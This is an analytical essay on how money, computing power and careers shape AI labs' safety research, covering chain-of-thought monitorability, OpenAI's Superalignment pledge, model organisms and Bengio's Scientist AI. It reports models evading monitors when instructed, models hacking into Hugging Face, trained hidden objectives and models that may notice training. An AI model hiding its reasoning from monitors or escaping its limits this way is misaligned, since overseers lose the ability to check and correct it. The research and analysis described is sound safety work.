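OpenAI did much of what the paper asked on measurement. It introduced its own tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025 and released most of the test data in April 2026. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, calls monitoring an important part of the company's safety strategy. In March 2026 OpenAI also began reporting how well a model can deliberately control its written reasoning, such as by avoiding a particular word. A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model would struggle to disguise its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning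 was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a test of whether a lab would give up a more efficient design to protect this kind of monitoring. According to press reports based on an anonymous source, part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer, which runs a token through some of its layers more than once so that it can reason more before it writes anything. The method is commercially attractive because it uses less computing power per prompt at a time when businesses complain about the cost of the best models (Fortune, 2026).

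Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, did not deny that Astra uses the technique. He said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so it should still have to write out much of its reasoning. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this did not satisfy critics, some of whom think a company should never make reasoning harder to monitor for the sake of performance. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's statement. That falls short of the open explanation of an architecture decision requested in the 2025 paper.

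OpenAI was more open about the test results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade its monitors when told to, although it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The company called readable reasoning a core goal of its research program and said it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit", but, as Gizmodo noted, it did not say what the limit was.

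Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, who was by then working at OpenAI, said Astra had become harder to monitor because it was more intelligent, not because its architecture had changed. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Korbak and Pachocki among the authors, found that better pretraining and some architectural changes both improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Korbak could still be right about Astra if the looping had little effect, but the study shows that architecture can matter. It also suggests that keeping the old architecture would only slow the loss of monitorability, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

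The November study also found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling their written reasoning, whereas the research accompanying the March scores had found the opposite in open-weight models. A reassuring score for one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the next.

Readable reasoning also takes extra computing power. Inc. Russia, citing earlier OpenAI research, reports that a small model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a larger model that writes less. The small model is easier to check but needs more computing power for the same result, and a lab answering many millions of requests would need the extra power for each one.

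To make models' written reasoning readable again, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a post-training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less readable through training. That result does not establish whether the method would work when the architecture itself lets a model reason silently. On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asked all labs to publish how their models' ability to reason without writing changes as pretraining improves, as OpenAI has done.

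### What the changes cost and which ones labs adopted

Among these changes, only data filtering is known to have reached a released model. It is inexpensive and leaves the rest of the training process unchanged. SoLU was also inexpensive, but its benefit faded in the largest model. Astra's looping is the architectural change that reportedly did reach a frontier model, and it makes computing cheaper but monitoring harder.

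| Change made or proposed for safety | Step | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU (Anthropic) | 4 | Almost none after the extra normalisation, which hid some concepts again | No reported use in a product |
| Weight-sparse transformers (OpenAI) | 4 | 100–1,000 times the computing power | Small research models |
| Pretraining data filtering (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 3 | No significant loss on harmless topics in Anthropic's test | OpenAI's 2025 open-weights model, and possibly GPT-4o |
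| MONA (Google DeepMind) | 3 | Loss of good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee | Its developers advise against it for current systems |
| Avoiding architectures that hide reasoning (joint proposal) | 4 | Giving up some cheaper designs | OpenAI measures readability but reportedly uses looping in Astra |

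## How do money, computing power and careers steer the work inside a company?

Cost seems to have influenced which safety changes labs made to their models. It also affects which safety projects a company starts and how long it continues them, whether the research is on ordinary models or alternative designs.

### Three motives and a forecast

To predict what companies would study, Delaney and colleagues considered how much research in each of their eleven categories would help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. They gave reasons rather than scores, but the expected benefits differ greatly between categories.

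| Motive | RLHF and its variants | Safety evaluations | Safety by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Fewer offensive answers, so fewer embarrassing incidents | Evidence for a claim that a model is safe, though a failed test would hurt | Little public attention, because any payoff is far off |
| Regulation | Fewer answers that the law may prohibit, such as advice on committing crimes | The EU AI Act already requires some tests | Governments can hardly require a result that nobody has achieved |
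| Usefulness | The largest benefit, since the model does what users ask | Some insight into how to draw out a model's abilities | None soon, and the first such systems may be less capable |

Within human-feedback research, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on RLHF, because it improves the next release, while debate between AI systems needs years of work before it could do the same.

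Companies have every motive to run evaluations, but a company that writes its own tests also has a reason to make them easy. Hiring an outside firm only partly solves this, because the firm may worry about losing the client if its tests are strict, a problem also seen in financial auditing. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought it might be useful for governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations, even though companies already run many of them.

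Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). That preference would favour a provably safe design as much as RLHF, provided the design could do the customers' work. But customers also want new models often. Anthropic's draft IPO prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A researcher improving the next model can show results within months, but one working on a new design would need the company to wait through several releases.

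In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues forecast that safety by design, multi-agent safety and model organisms of misalignment might progress slowly without funding from outside the companies. They expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, which limits the harm a misaligned model can do.

Later paper counts use different categories, but the companies' descriptions of their own teams allow a rough check of the forecast. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, surveyed companies about their technical safety teams. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including one for "safety oversight & control". Control had no papers in the 2024 count, so that part of the forecast looks right. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, a red team and a safeguards group, and said it had others. Neither company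 listed a team for systems built on different principles, which agrees with the forecast for safety by design. Team names are an imprecise measure, though, since OpenAI's sparse networks would probably come under interpretability.

The forecast for multi-agent safety is harder to judge. Companies now have a practical need for it. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Delaney and colleagues had expected the subject to become more relevant as companies built agents. Their main reason for pessimism was that it is unclear who is to blame when systems from different developers interact badly, and a company's monitoring of its own agents does not address that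 problem.

### Model organisms of misalignment

A model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it, much as biologists study mice. Delaney and colleagues found only one such paper among the 80 and saw little reason for companies to write more. News that a company had built a deceptive model on purpose might alarm the public. The results could strengthen the case for regulation, or help a court find that the company knew about a danger and neglected it. The models are also simpler than the best ones on sale, so companies learn little from them about improving products.

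Companies have nevertheless done much more of it since. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged teams of colleagues to identify it. The company later released an open-source version for others to use. OpenAI studied how training a model to give wrong answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others.

Staff values may help explain a company's choice of research. Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis, but wondered whether Anthropic's many interpretability papers reflected the company's particular history more than any general corporate incentive. They also noted that Anthropic researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue that work against their employer's interests.

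Another explanation is that the three motives do apply and the 2024 analysis underrated them. A company that wants to claim its audits would catch a misaligned model needs one to test them on, so the work has some value for reputation and regulation. It is also fairly cheap, because researchers can adjust an existing model instead of training a new one.

Values alone would not explain why this research grew while safety by design did not, since neither does much for a product. Researchers who care about catastrophic risk and expect powerful AI soon would choose research that gives results on current models within months. If values are part of the explanation, their effect seems to depend on how soon the labs expect powerful AI.

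### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded the team in May 2024.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company's Superalignment team never received close to that share, citing about six people familiar with the team's work. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely refused. The team did publish a study of a weaker model supervising a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

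The same source said OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when the team closed. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units a year and the total then tripled annually. Twenty units spread over four years would be five units a year, which is 5% of the company's total in the first year and about 0.2% in the fourth.

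OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In a letter later in 2024, it said that it had promised at least 20% to safety work across the whole company, not to a single team, and that it was still keeping the promise. OpenAI has not explained which work counts as safety work, so outsiders cannot check whether it is keeping the promise.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff forced Altman's return. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Kahn's sources were anonymous and mostly sympathetic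 to the team, so their agreement that there was a shortage is stronger evidence than any one account of its cause. They also said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. A research programme that depends on a board member's influence is not very secure, even if the company has publicly promised to support it.

OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members into other research groups. *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, a newsletter by Holmes, makes the case for this, though Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. Researchers who work beside the team training the next model can influence it and may get chips more easily, but they are also likely to end up working on that model's problems. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered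 Leike by stressing rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn read as a move away from theoretical work on future systems.

The Superalignment team worked on ordinary language models, so the lab was not abandoning an alternative design when it closed the team. The closure shows that safety research with a distant payoff can fail to get enough chips even when it fits the dominant approach. Research on an alternative design would need more chips from the start, because the researchers would have to train their own model instead of using an existing one.

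### What labs disclose about computing power and staff

Since then, labs have disclosed little about the resources they give to safety. The survey for the *AI Safety Index* asked each company roughly how many full-time technical staff its safety teams had. Z.ai, a Chinese company, answered "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams but gave no numbers.

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies report how they divide their computing power, and it released figures of its own. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint. Within the part of that research that AI systems drive, the share was about 12%. If AI-driven work took a quarter of the total, for example, safety would have had 12% of that quarter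 and only 4% of everything else. The difference fits the labs' hope of using current models as safety researchers.

These percentages come from only one week, which the company chose. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers them conservative, and that some safety research needs expert staff more than chips. It is also unclear how much of the total is research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6–12% as going to safety monitoring, whereas Mint and Business Today describe it as safety work in general. Neither description separates research on existing models from research on other designs.

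The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research, and that this research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled people. The public version listed computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If all of that had gone to research and development, 6% would be about $540 million. But much of it pays for answering customers' requests, so the real amount must be well below that.

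According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the hours its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who moved from other areas. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

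After that incident, OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but the two amounts are not comparable, and the pledge was for research rather than monitoring. Still, OpenAI accepted a large, continuing use of computing power once its own models had caused visible harm and held up training. A company has a much stronger reason to pay for a safeguard that lets work resume than for research whose benefit it may not see for ten years.

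Even researchers who never train a large model now depend on a share of the company's computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026. At that rate, a team the size of Superalignment would use about $60,000 worth of coding agents a day, before training any models.

### Departures and the cost of leaving

Leike went to Anthropic to continue research on using AI to help with safety. At least six safety researchers from other OpenAI teams had also left in the months before Kahn's report, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had lost trust in the company's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded another group, its mission alignment team, and reassigned its members (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's former leader became the company's "chief futurist".

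People have left Anthropic as well as OpenAI over safety. Ghaffary reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The people who left these companies complained about priorities, trust, computing power and the AI race. None is on record as leaving because an employer refused to let them build a safer kind of system.

Two better-known departures did concern new kinds of system, but both researchers were looking for more capable AI, not working on safety. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. He had long argued that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 and said he wanted to explore research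 that was hard to do there.

Their departures are still relevant to safety by design. A new architecture that might beat the transformer could make a company a fortune, yet two senior researchers apparently found it easier to pursue such ideas elsewhere. A junior safety researcher who proposes a design that may be weaker than the current product has less to offer an employer and less influence. This evidence is only suggestive, because two people are a small sample, Meta was reorganising its AI work at the time, and the companies might have treated another proposal differently.

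Pay also gives people a reason to stay. Investors valued Anthropic at about $300 billion in December 2025 and an estimated $965 billion by May 2026. Ignoring any dilution from new shares, a holding worth $1 million at the first valuation would be worth $3.2 million at the second. Employees who leave with their shares keep that gain but give up future grants, and universities and nonprofits have nothing similar to offer. In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested shares from former staff who criticised it. After Vox reported on the agreements, Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Kahn's sources gave the risk of losing shares as one reason for staying anonymous, which suggests that the public record of complaints from inside companies is incomplete.

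### Publication limits

The companies decide what outsiders learn about their research, and outsiders rely heavily on that research. After adjusting for shared authorship, the five companies in Strauss and colleagues' collection of generative AI papers had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, or about 78 citations per paper. The six universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations, or about 22 per paper. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

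Strauss and colleagues argue that companies increasingly keep their findings internal and are tying research teams more closely to product teams. According to press reports in April 2025, Google DeepMind had started delaying generative AI papers by six months if it considered them strategically important, and had made approval harder to get. Some of its safety researchers have also complained in private that getting permission to publish has become harder, though this is second-hand.

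Companies often publish safety work on current models more freely than research on new architectures. In December 2025, OpenAI started a blog to share alignment research still in progress. A paper on detecting deception helps a company's reputation and reveals little to competitors, whereas a promising new architecture is a trade secret. Outsiders therefore see a great deal of refinement and very little architectural research. They learned from press reports, not a paper, that GPT-6 Astra uses looping.

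Unpublished failures matter too. If a lab tried a safer design in 2024 and gave up because it needed too much computing power, academics might spend years rediscovering that. They might also take the absence of papers on an idea as evidence that it had no promise, when nobody had tried it. OpenAI's paper on sparse networks is valuable partly because it plainly reported how much computing power its method needed. Graduate students choose topics partly by reading what the leading labs publish, so selective publication probably pushes people who have never worked for a company towards the same problems.

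### Do the new laws reward testing over redesign?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to reduce that risk. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks too, and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028.

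Suppose a lab can spend $10 million on either tests for dangerous abilities or a prototype of a safer architecture. The tests can go into the framework this year, and an auditor can check that the lab ran them. The prototype does nothing for compliance until it is developed into a model that the law covers. Even then, the safer design would not reduce the lab's duties, which depend on its revenue and the computing power it used in training, not on how the system works. In the short run, the laws make testing a better investment than redesign.

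Incentives could change in the long run. If a company could show that its system would never reach a dangerous threshold, the system would be much cheaper to assess and auditors would have less to dispute. Delaney and colleagues suggested that governments might eventually require safety by design if the research produced promising results. But that legal incentive would appear only after the research had succeeded.

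So far the visible effect has been on the companies' safety frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers found that the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some cited what competitors might do. The reviewers also criticised the reliance on interpretability and on reading a model's reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

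Federal policy pushes labs in the same direction as state policy. The White House finished a framework in August 2026 for voluntary testing of models before release. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticises it for leaving key terms undefined and exempting open-weight models. In June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Such an order can cost a company a lot, so labs have a strong reason to reduce what a model can do in the wrong hands. Filters and access controls do this quickly for an existing model.

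A law could instead limit the risk and let companies choose how to meet the limit. Developers would then look for the cheapest way to comply, and some might find that it is a different design. Regulators would first need a trustworthy way to measure the risk, which is much of what evaluation researchers are trying to produce.

### Telling incentives from beliefs

The labs' stated beliefs about AI timelines and current methods also favour refining today's models. Either these beliefs or commercial motives could explain most of what the labs now do, but the two should lead to different behaviour in some situations.

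| Situation | If money and reputation decide | If the stated beliefs decide |
|---|---|---|
| A safety project would embarrass the company or has no product use | The company rarely funds it | The company funds it if it reduces risk |
| Computing power runs short | Safety's share falls | Safety's share holds, or rises as models become more capable |
| Someone proposes a small project on an alternative design | Almost always refused | Sometimes accepted, in case the current recipe fails |
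| Progress in capabilities stalls | Researchers move to products | Researchers move to slower, more basic work |

Anthropic's model organisms fit the right-hand column, and Superalignment's rejected requests for chips fit the middle one. Anthropic also disclosed in its latest filing that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which lost it time in a competitive race. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator thezvi complains that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a poor guide to a company's beliefs, because it is written for investors.

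OpenAI increased its safety work after the Hugging Face incident, but its motive is unclear. A company protecting its reputation would respond to a public failure, and so would one that believes in learning from each release. An increase before any incident, when only internal tests had shown a problem, would be better evidence that the company was acting on its beliefs rather than protecting its reputation.

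Beliefs and incentives also influence each other. People who think large language models are a dead end are less likely to join a company that sells them, and LeCun, who thought so, left one. Those who stay may sincerely believe that the current approach will last, but so many of them agree because of whom their employer hires and promotes. Outside researchers also mostly study current models, which is evidence against a purely commercial explanation.

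Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. Several years of data would show whether safety's share of computing power falls when customer demand exceeds the supply of chips. The data would be much more informative if they separated monitoring, research on current models and research on other designs, since a lab could hold the total at 6% while devoting no computing power to research on other designs.

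## What do the main alternatives propose, and how far have they got?

The main alternatives are at very different stages, from a mathematical argument to a working robot arm. The most detailed proposal that began as safety work is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero has been developing in Montreal since June 2025.

### Scientist AI in its 2025 form

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three ingredients: intelligence (the ability to gain and use knowledge), affordances (the means to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning, while a classifier that only learns to match its data is not. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so a very intelligent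 system would be safe if it had no goals and few means to act.

Bengio and colleagues' design has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the observed data, written as statements about cause and effect, and weights them by how well they explain it. An inference machine uses the weighted theories to give the probability that a proposed answer to a question is correct, and keeps no memory between questions. The group wanted the system to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build more capable systems safely.

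They planned in two stages, in case dangerous agents arrived early. In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, a program that blocks risky actions. In the long term, they would train a system from scratch, because a fine-tuned model might keep behavior it learned from imitating people and being trained with rewards. They also warned that users could turn the finished predictor into an agent by wrapping it in a program that acts on its answers.

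The 2025 paper presents its argument without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) provides the mathematics for one component, the predictor.

### Separating "someone claimed X" from "X"

An ordinary language model learns which words tend to follow which, so a falsehood that many people repeat becomes a likely continuation. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but a step called contextualisation would first convert every record into either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that somebody said something, with the source and date.

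Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The training record is only that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Contextualisation treats any doubtful record as a communication act, meaning a record that someone said something, so most of the web would be treated this way.

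The predictor is then trained to explain why people said what they said. Whenever a record contains a claim X, a second trained component, the Explainer, must offer "X is true" as one possible explanation, alongside others such as "the author was paid to say X". The predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities until together they fit all the records. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the records well, but they treat this as an assumption to test on a real system. Their reasoning is that one fact about a chemical can explain laboratory readings, textbooks and news articles in several languages, whereas a theory that only people's statements exist needs a new explanation for each article.

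If it holds, a user can ask about X itself, not just what people say about X. Bengio writes in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

### One question worked through the system

The predictor is meant to estimate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from combining a prior belief with the evidence. For a question with context *x*, a possible answer *y* and a dataset *D*, this is *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*). Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug damages the liver. The dataset contains five news articles calling the drug harmless and one trial that found raised liver enzymes. The numbers below are invented.

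1. **Ingest.** The trial readings enter the dataset as factual observations and the five articles as communication acts.
2. **Explain.** The Explainer proposes hidden statements that might matter, including "the drug damages the liver" and "all five articles repeat one press release".
3. **Predict.** Before any evidence, the probability of damage is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The trial result is 16 times as likely if the drug is harmful. A claim that it is harmless is two-thirds as likely if the drug is harmful. If the articles repeat one press release, they count once, and the odds become (1/9) × 16 × (2/3) = 1.19, a probability of 54%. If the journalists worked independently, the articles count five times, and the odds become (1/9) × 16 × (2/3)⁵ = 0.23, or 19%. If the data make the press-release explanation 60% likely, the answer is 0.6 × 54% + 0.4 × 19%, or about 40%.
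4. **Check.** Separate code, called the scaffold, asks the predictor how likely a designated harm would be if the system released this answer and if it stayed silent. It releases the answer only if the difference is small.

An ordinary language model has no step that checks whether the five articles are one piece of evidence or five, although it may well have learned to treat press releases with caution.

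The guardrail in the fourth step measures the rise in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the harm. Suppose people have defined the harm as serious injury to a patient. If the probability is 0.1% when the system stays silent and 0.12% when it answers, the log-odds rise by 0.18, and a threshold of 0.5 lets the answer through. A request for a way to injure someone's liver without detection might raise the probability from 0.1% to 1%, which raises the log-odds by 2.3, so the system would return "no prediction". The comparison assumes that silence is safe, which is doubtful for a doctor with a sick patient. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

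A forecast can also change the thing it forecasts. Suppose publishing a probability *q* that a bank will fail makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8*q*. Then the only forecast that remains correct after publication is *q* = 0.5. The scaffold searches for such a value. If there are several, it chooses among them by written criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm.

### Consequence invariance

Training a system for accuracy can teach it to influence the world. If a lab kept whichever version of a forecaster proved most accurate after release, it would favour versions that made self-fulfilling forecasts. Consequence invariance is a rule against this. The training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions may depend only on the fixed dataset and the prior, not on the actual, predicted or desired effects of the system's answers. The predictor still learns to forecast those effects,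 and later events can enter the dataset for a new training run as ordinary records.

The rule would be harder for a company to follow than for a research group. A company that keeps the version its customers like best is choosing a model by the effects of its answers, and RLHF involves thousands of such choices.

The formal definition considers ways of relabelling possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve every prior probability. A consequence-invariant predictor must give the relabelled question the same answer as the original. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that steps left or right along a number line, where the predictor's published forecast influences the direction. Left and right are mirror images, so an invariant predictor cannot steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally hard towards −5.

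It could still steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They also concede that the formal condition is hard to check from a system's answers. The condition applies only to the training process, since a half-trained network will make lopsided errors.

### What the safety bound says

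With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the ideal posterior. A real one will not, so the remaining worry is a predictor whose errors happen to add up to a catastrophe. The central theorem limits the chance that training has produced such a predictor at any step:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictor | One whose answers, even behind the guardrail, raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering |
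| Loss band | A group of predictors with about the same training loss, so roughly equally far from the ideal posterior |
| *R*_shell | The largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band, among networks with random starting weights |
| *C*_bad | The most by which training multiplies that share within any band |

If one in a billion networks in the worst band were dangerous (*R*_shell) and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000 (*C*_bad), the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million. The dangerous share of training's results in each band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, and the overall chance is an average of those shares, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether *C*_bad and *R*_shell are small.

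Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell is tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to gradually make 100 healthy users ill, the predictor would have to wrongly approve about 100 critical replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

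A neural network's errors are rarely independent. A network that underrates the danger of warm, flattering replies will underrate it in all 100 conversations. If one predictor in 10,000 had that flaw, the share of dangerous predictors would be 10^−4. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

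The argument for a small *C*_bad is that nothing in training points towards the dangerous group, so any concentration there would be accidental. Nobody can directly compute *C*_bad or *R*_shell. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The bands where a useful predictor would lie are also the hardest to sample, because random networks almost never reach a low loss.

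The full safety case needs further assumptions:

- The prior and the dataset must be neutral, so that nobody has chosen them to steer the system's answers.
- The same causal laws must hold in the future as in the past.
- The ideal posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. This does not follow from checking each answer. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the rises simply added up, a harm with a probability of 0.1% would reach 96%, though every answer passed the threshold of 0.5.
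- The network must start from random weights and not from a pretrained language model.

Because of the last condition, the theorem would not cover the guardrail LawZero hopes to build first, by fine-tuning an existing model. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated mistakes, several predictors interacting, or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a formal case resting on assumptions. It also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor's training, but a guardrail that withholds answers makes the whole system less useful.

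### Objections that Bengio and colleagues answer

| Objection | Reply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and other contested claims may be neither true nor false | The dataset records who made the claim, which is a plain fact | The system has no guarantee of reaching moral truth |
| Nearly all text consists of claims, so questions about facts may fail outside science | Every claim makes the predictor estimate the fact behind it | Whether this works in a trained system |
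| A system that wants accurate predictions may learn to influence events | No training signal depends on the effects of its answers | Whether the formal rule captures the informal one |
| Training may produce a scheming predictor by accident | Scheming needs a rare pattern of coordinated errors | The real size of *R*_shell and *C*_bad |
| The system may know things that its answers do not reveal | It must explain itself in statements whose probabilities training checks against each other | Knowledge that it cannot put into words |
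| Exact Bayesian inference is impossible with finite computing power | It can approximate, leave a safety margin and abstain when unsure | How large the error is at a realistic size |
| Useful AI has to run experiments and use tools | Separate code that people can audit does the acting | The safety of the resulting agent |

The fifth objection is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved. A hidden planner inside the network could give sensible explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a planner would have to make a long series of coordinated errors, which is the rare pattern the theorem covers. This defence is therefore no stronger than the estimate of how rare that pattern is.

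### Would anyone prefer a predictor to an agent?

Bengio now plans to build an agent as well as a predictor. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he said the agent would be his next step after the guardrail and would have the same kind of safety guarantee. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal safely, and choose accordingly. Its advantage over other agents would be that people could read its goals in the question given to the predictor and in the surrounding code. The July 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to later work.

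Readers who commented on the interview doubted that Scientist AI would be enough. One argued that an army whose AI answers questions about where to aim seemed bound to lose to an army whose AI holds the gun and fires, and that a company with an excellent advice program would have the same problem against a rival staffed entirely by AI agents. This commenter also did not see how a system without direct reinforcement learning could match agents at acting. Another thought Scientist AI would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligence, when developers would have time to build it carefully. Without a ban, this second commenter expected many users to skip asking whether a plan was safe and just ask how to build superintelligence.

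Bengio agrees that technical safety would not be enough without international agreements. He also thinks Scientist AI could outperform current models at reasoning, because a model that has learned the causes of things should handle unfamiliar situations better. Wiblin objected that companies would already be investing if that were likely. Bengio answered that they were too focused on small improvements to current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. The mathematics is now public, but it concerns safety and accuracy in the limit. It also includes an argument that the new training format loses no information, so a good predictor could in principle reproduce everything an ordinary language model predicts. Bengio and colleagues say they have not tested this.

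### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published no results from a trained Scientist AI. The July 2026 paper sets requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm. That step may be expensive, because something has to judge the status of every record in a training collection. Anthropic found it too expensive to filter all its pretraining data with a large model, and contextualisation requires subtler judgement than filtering does.

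In the experimental paper on LawZero's research page, researchers tested other developers' models, which had 8 to 32 billion weights. They disturbed a model's internal activations while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. Some could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers use during training. A model might therefore be able to notice that it was being trained. This supports the worry behind Scientist AI, but the experiments did not test that design.

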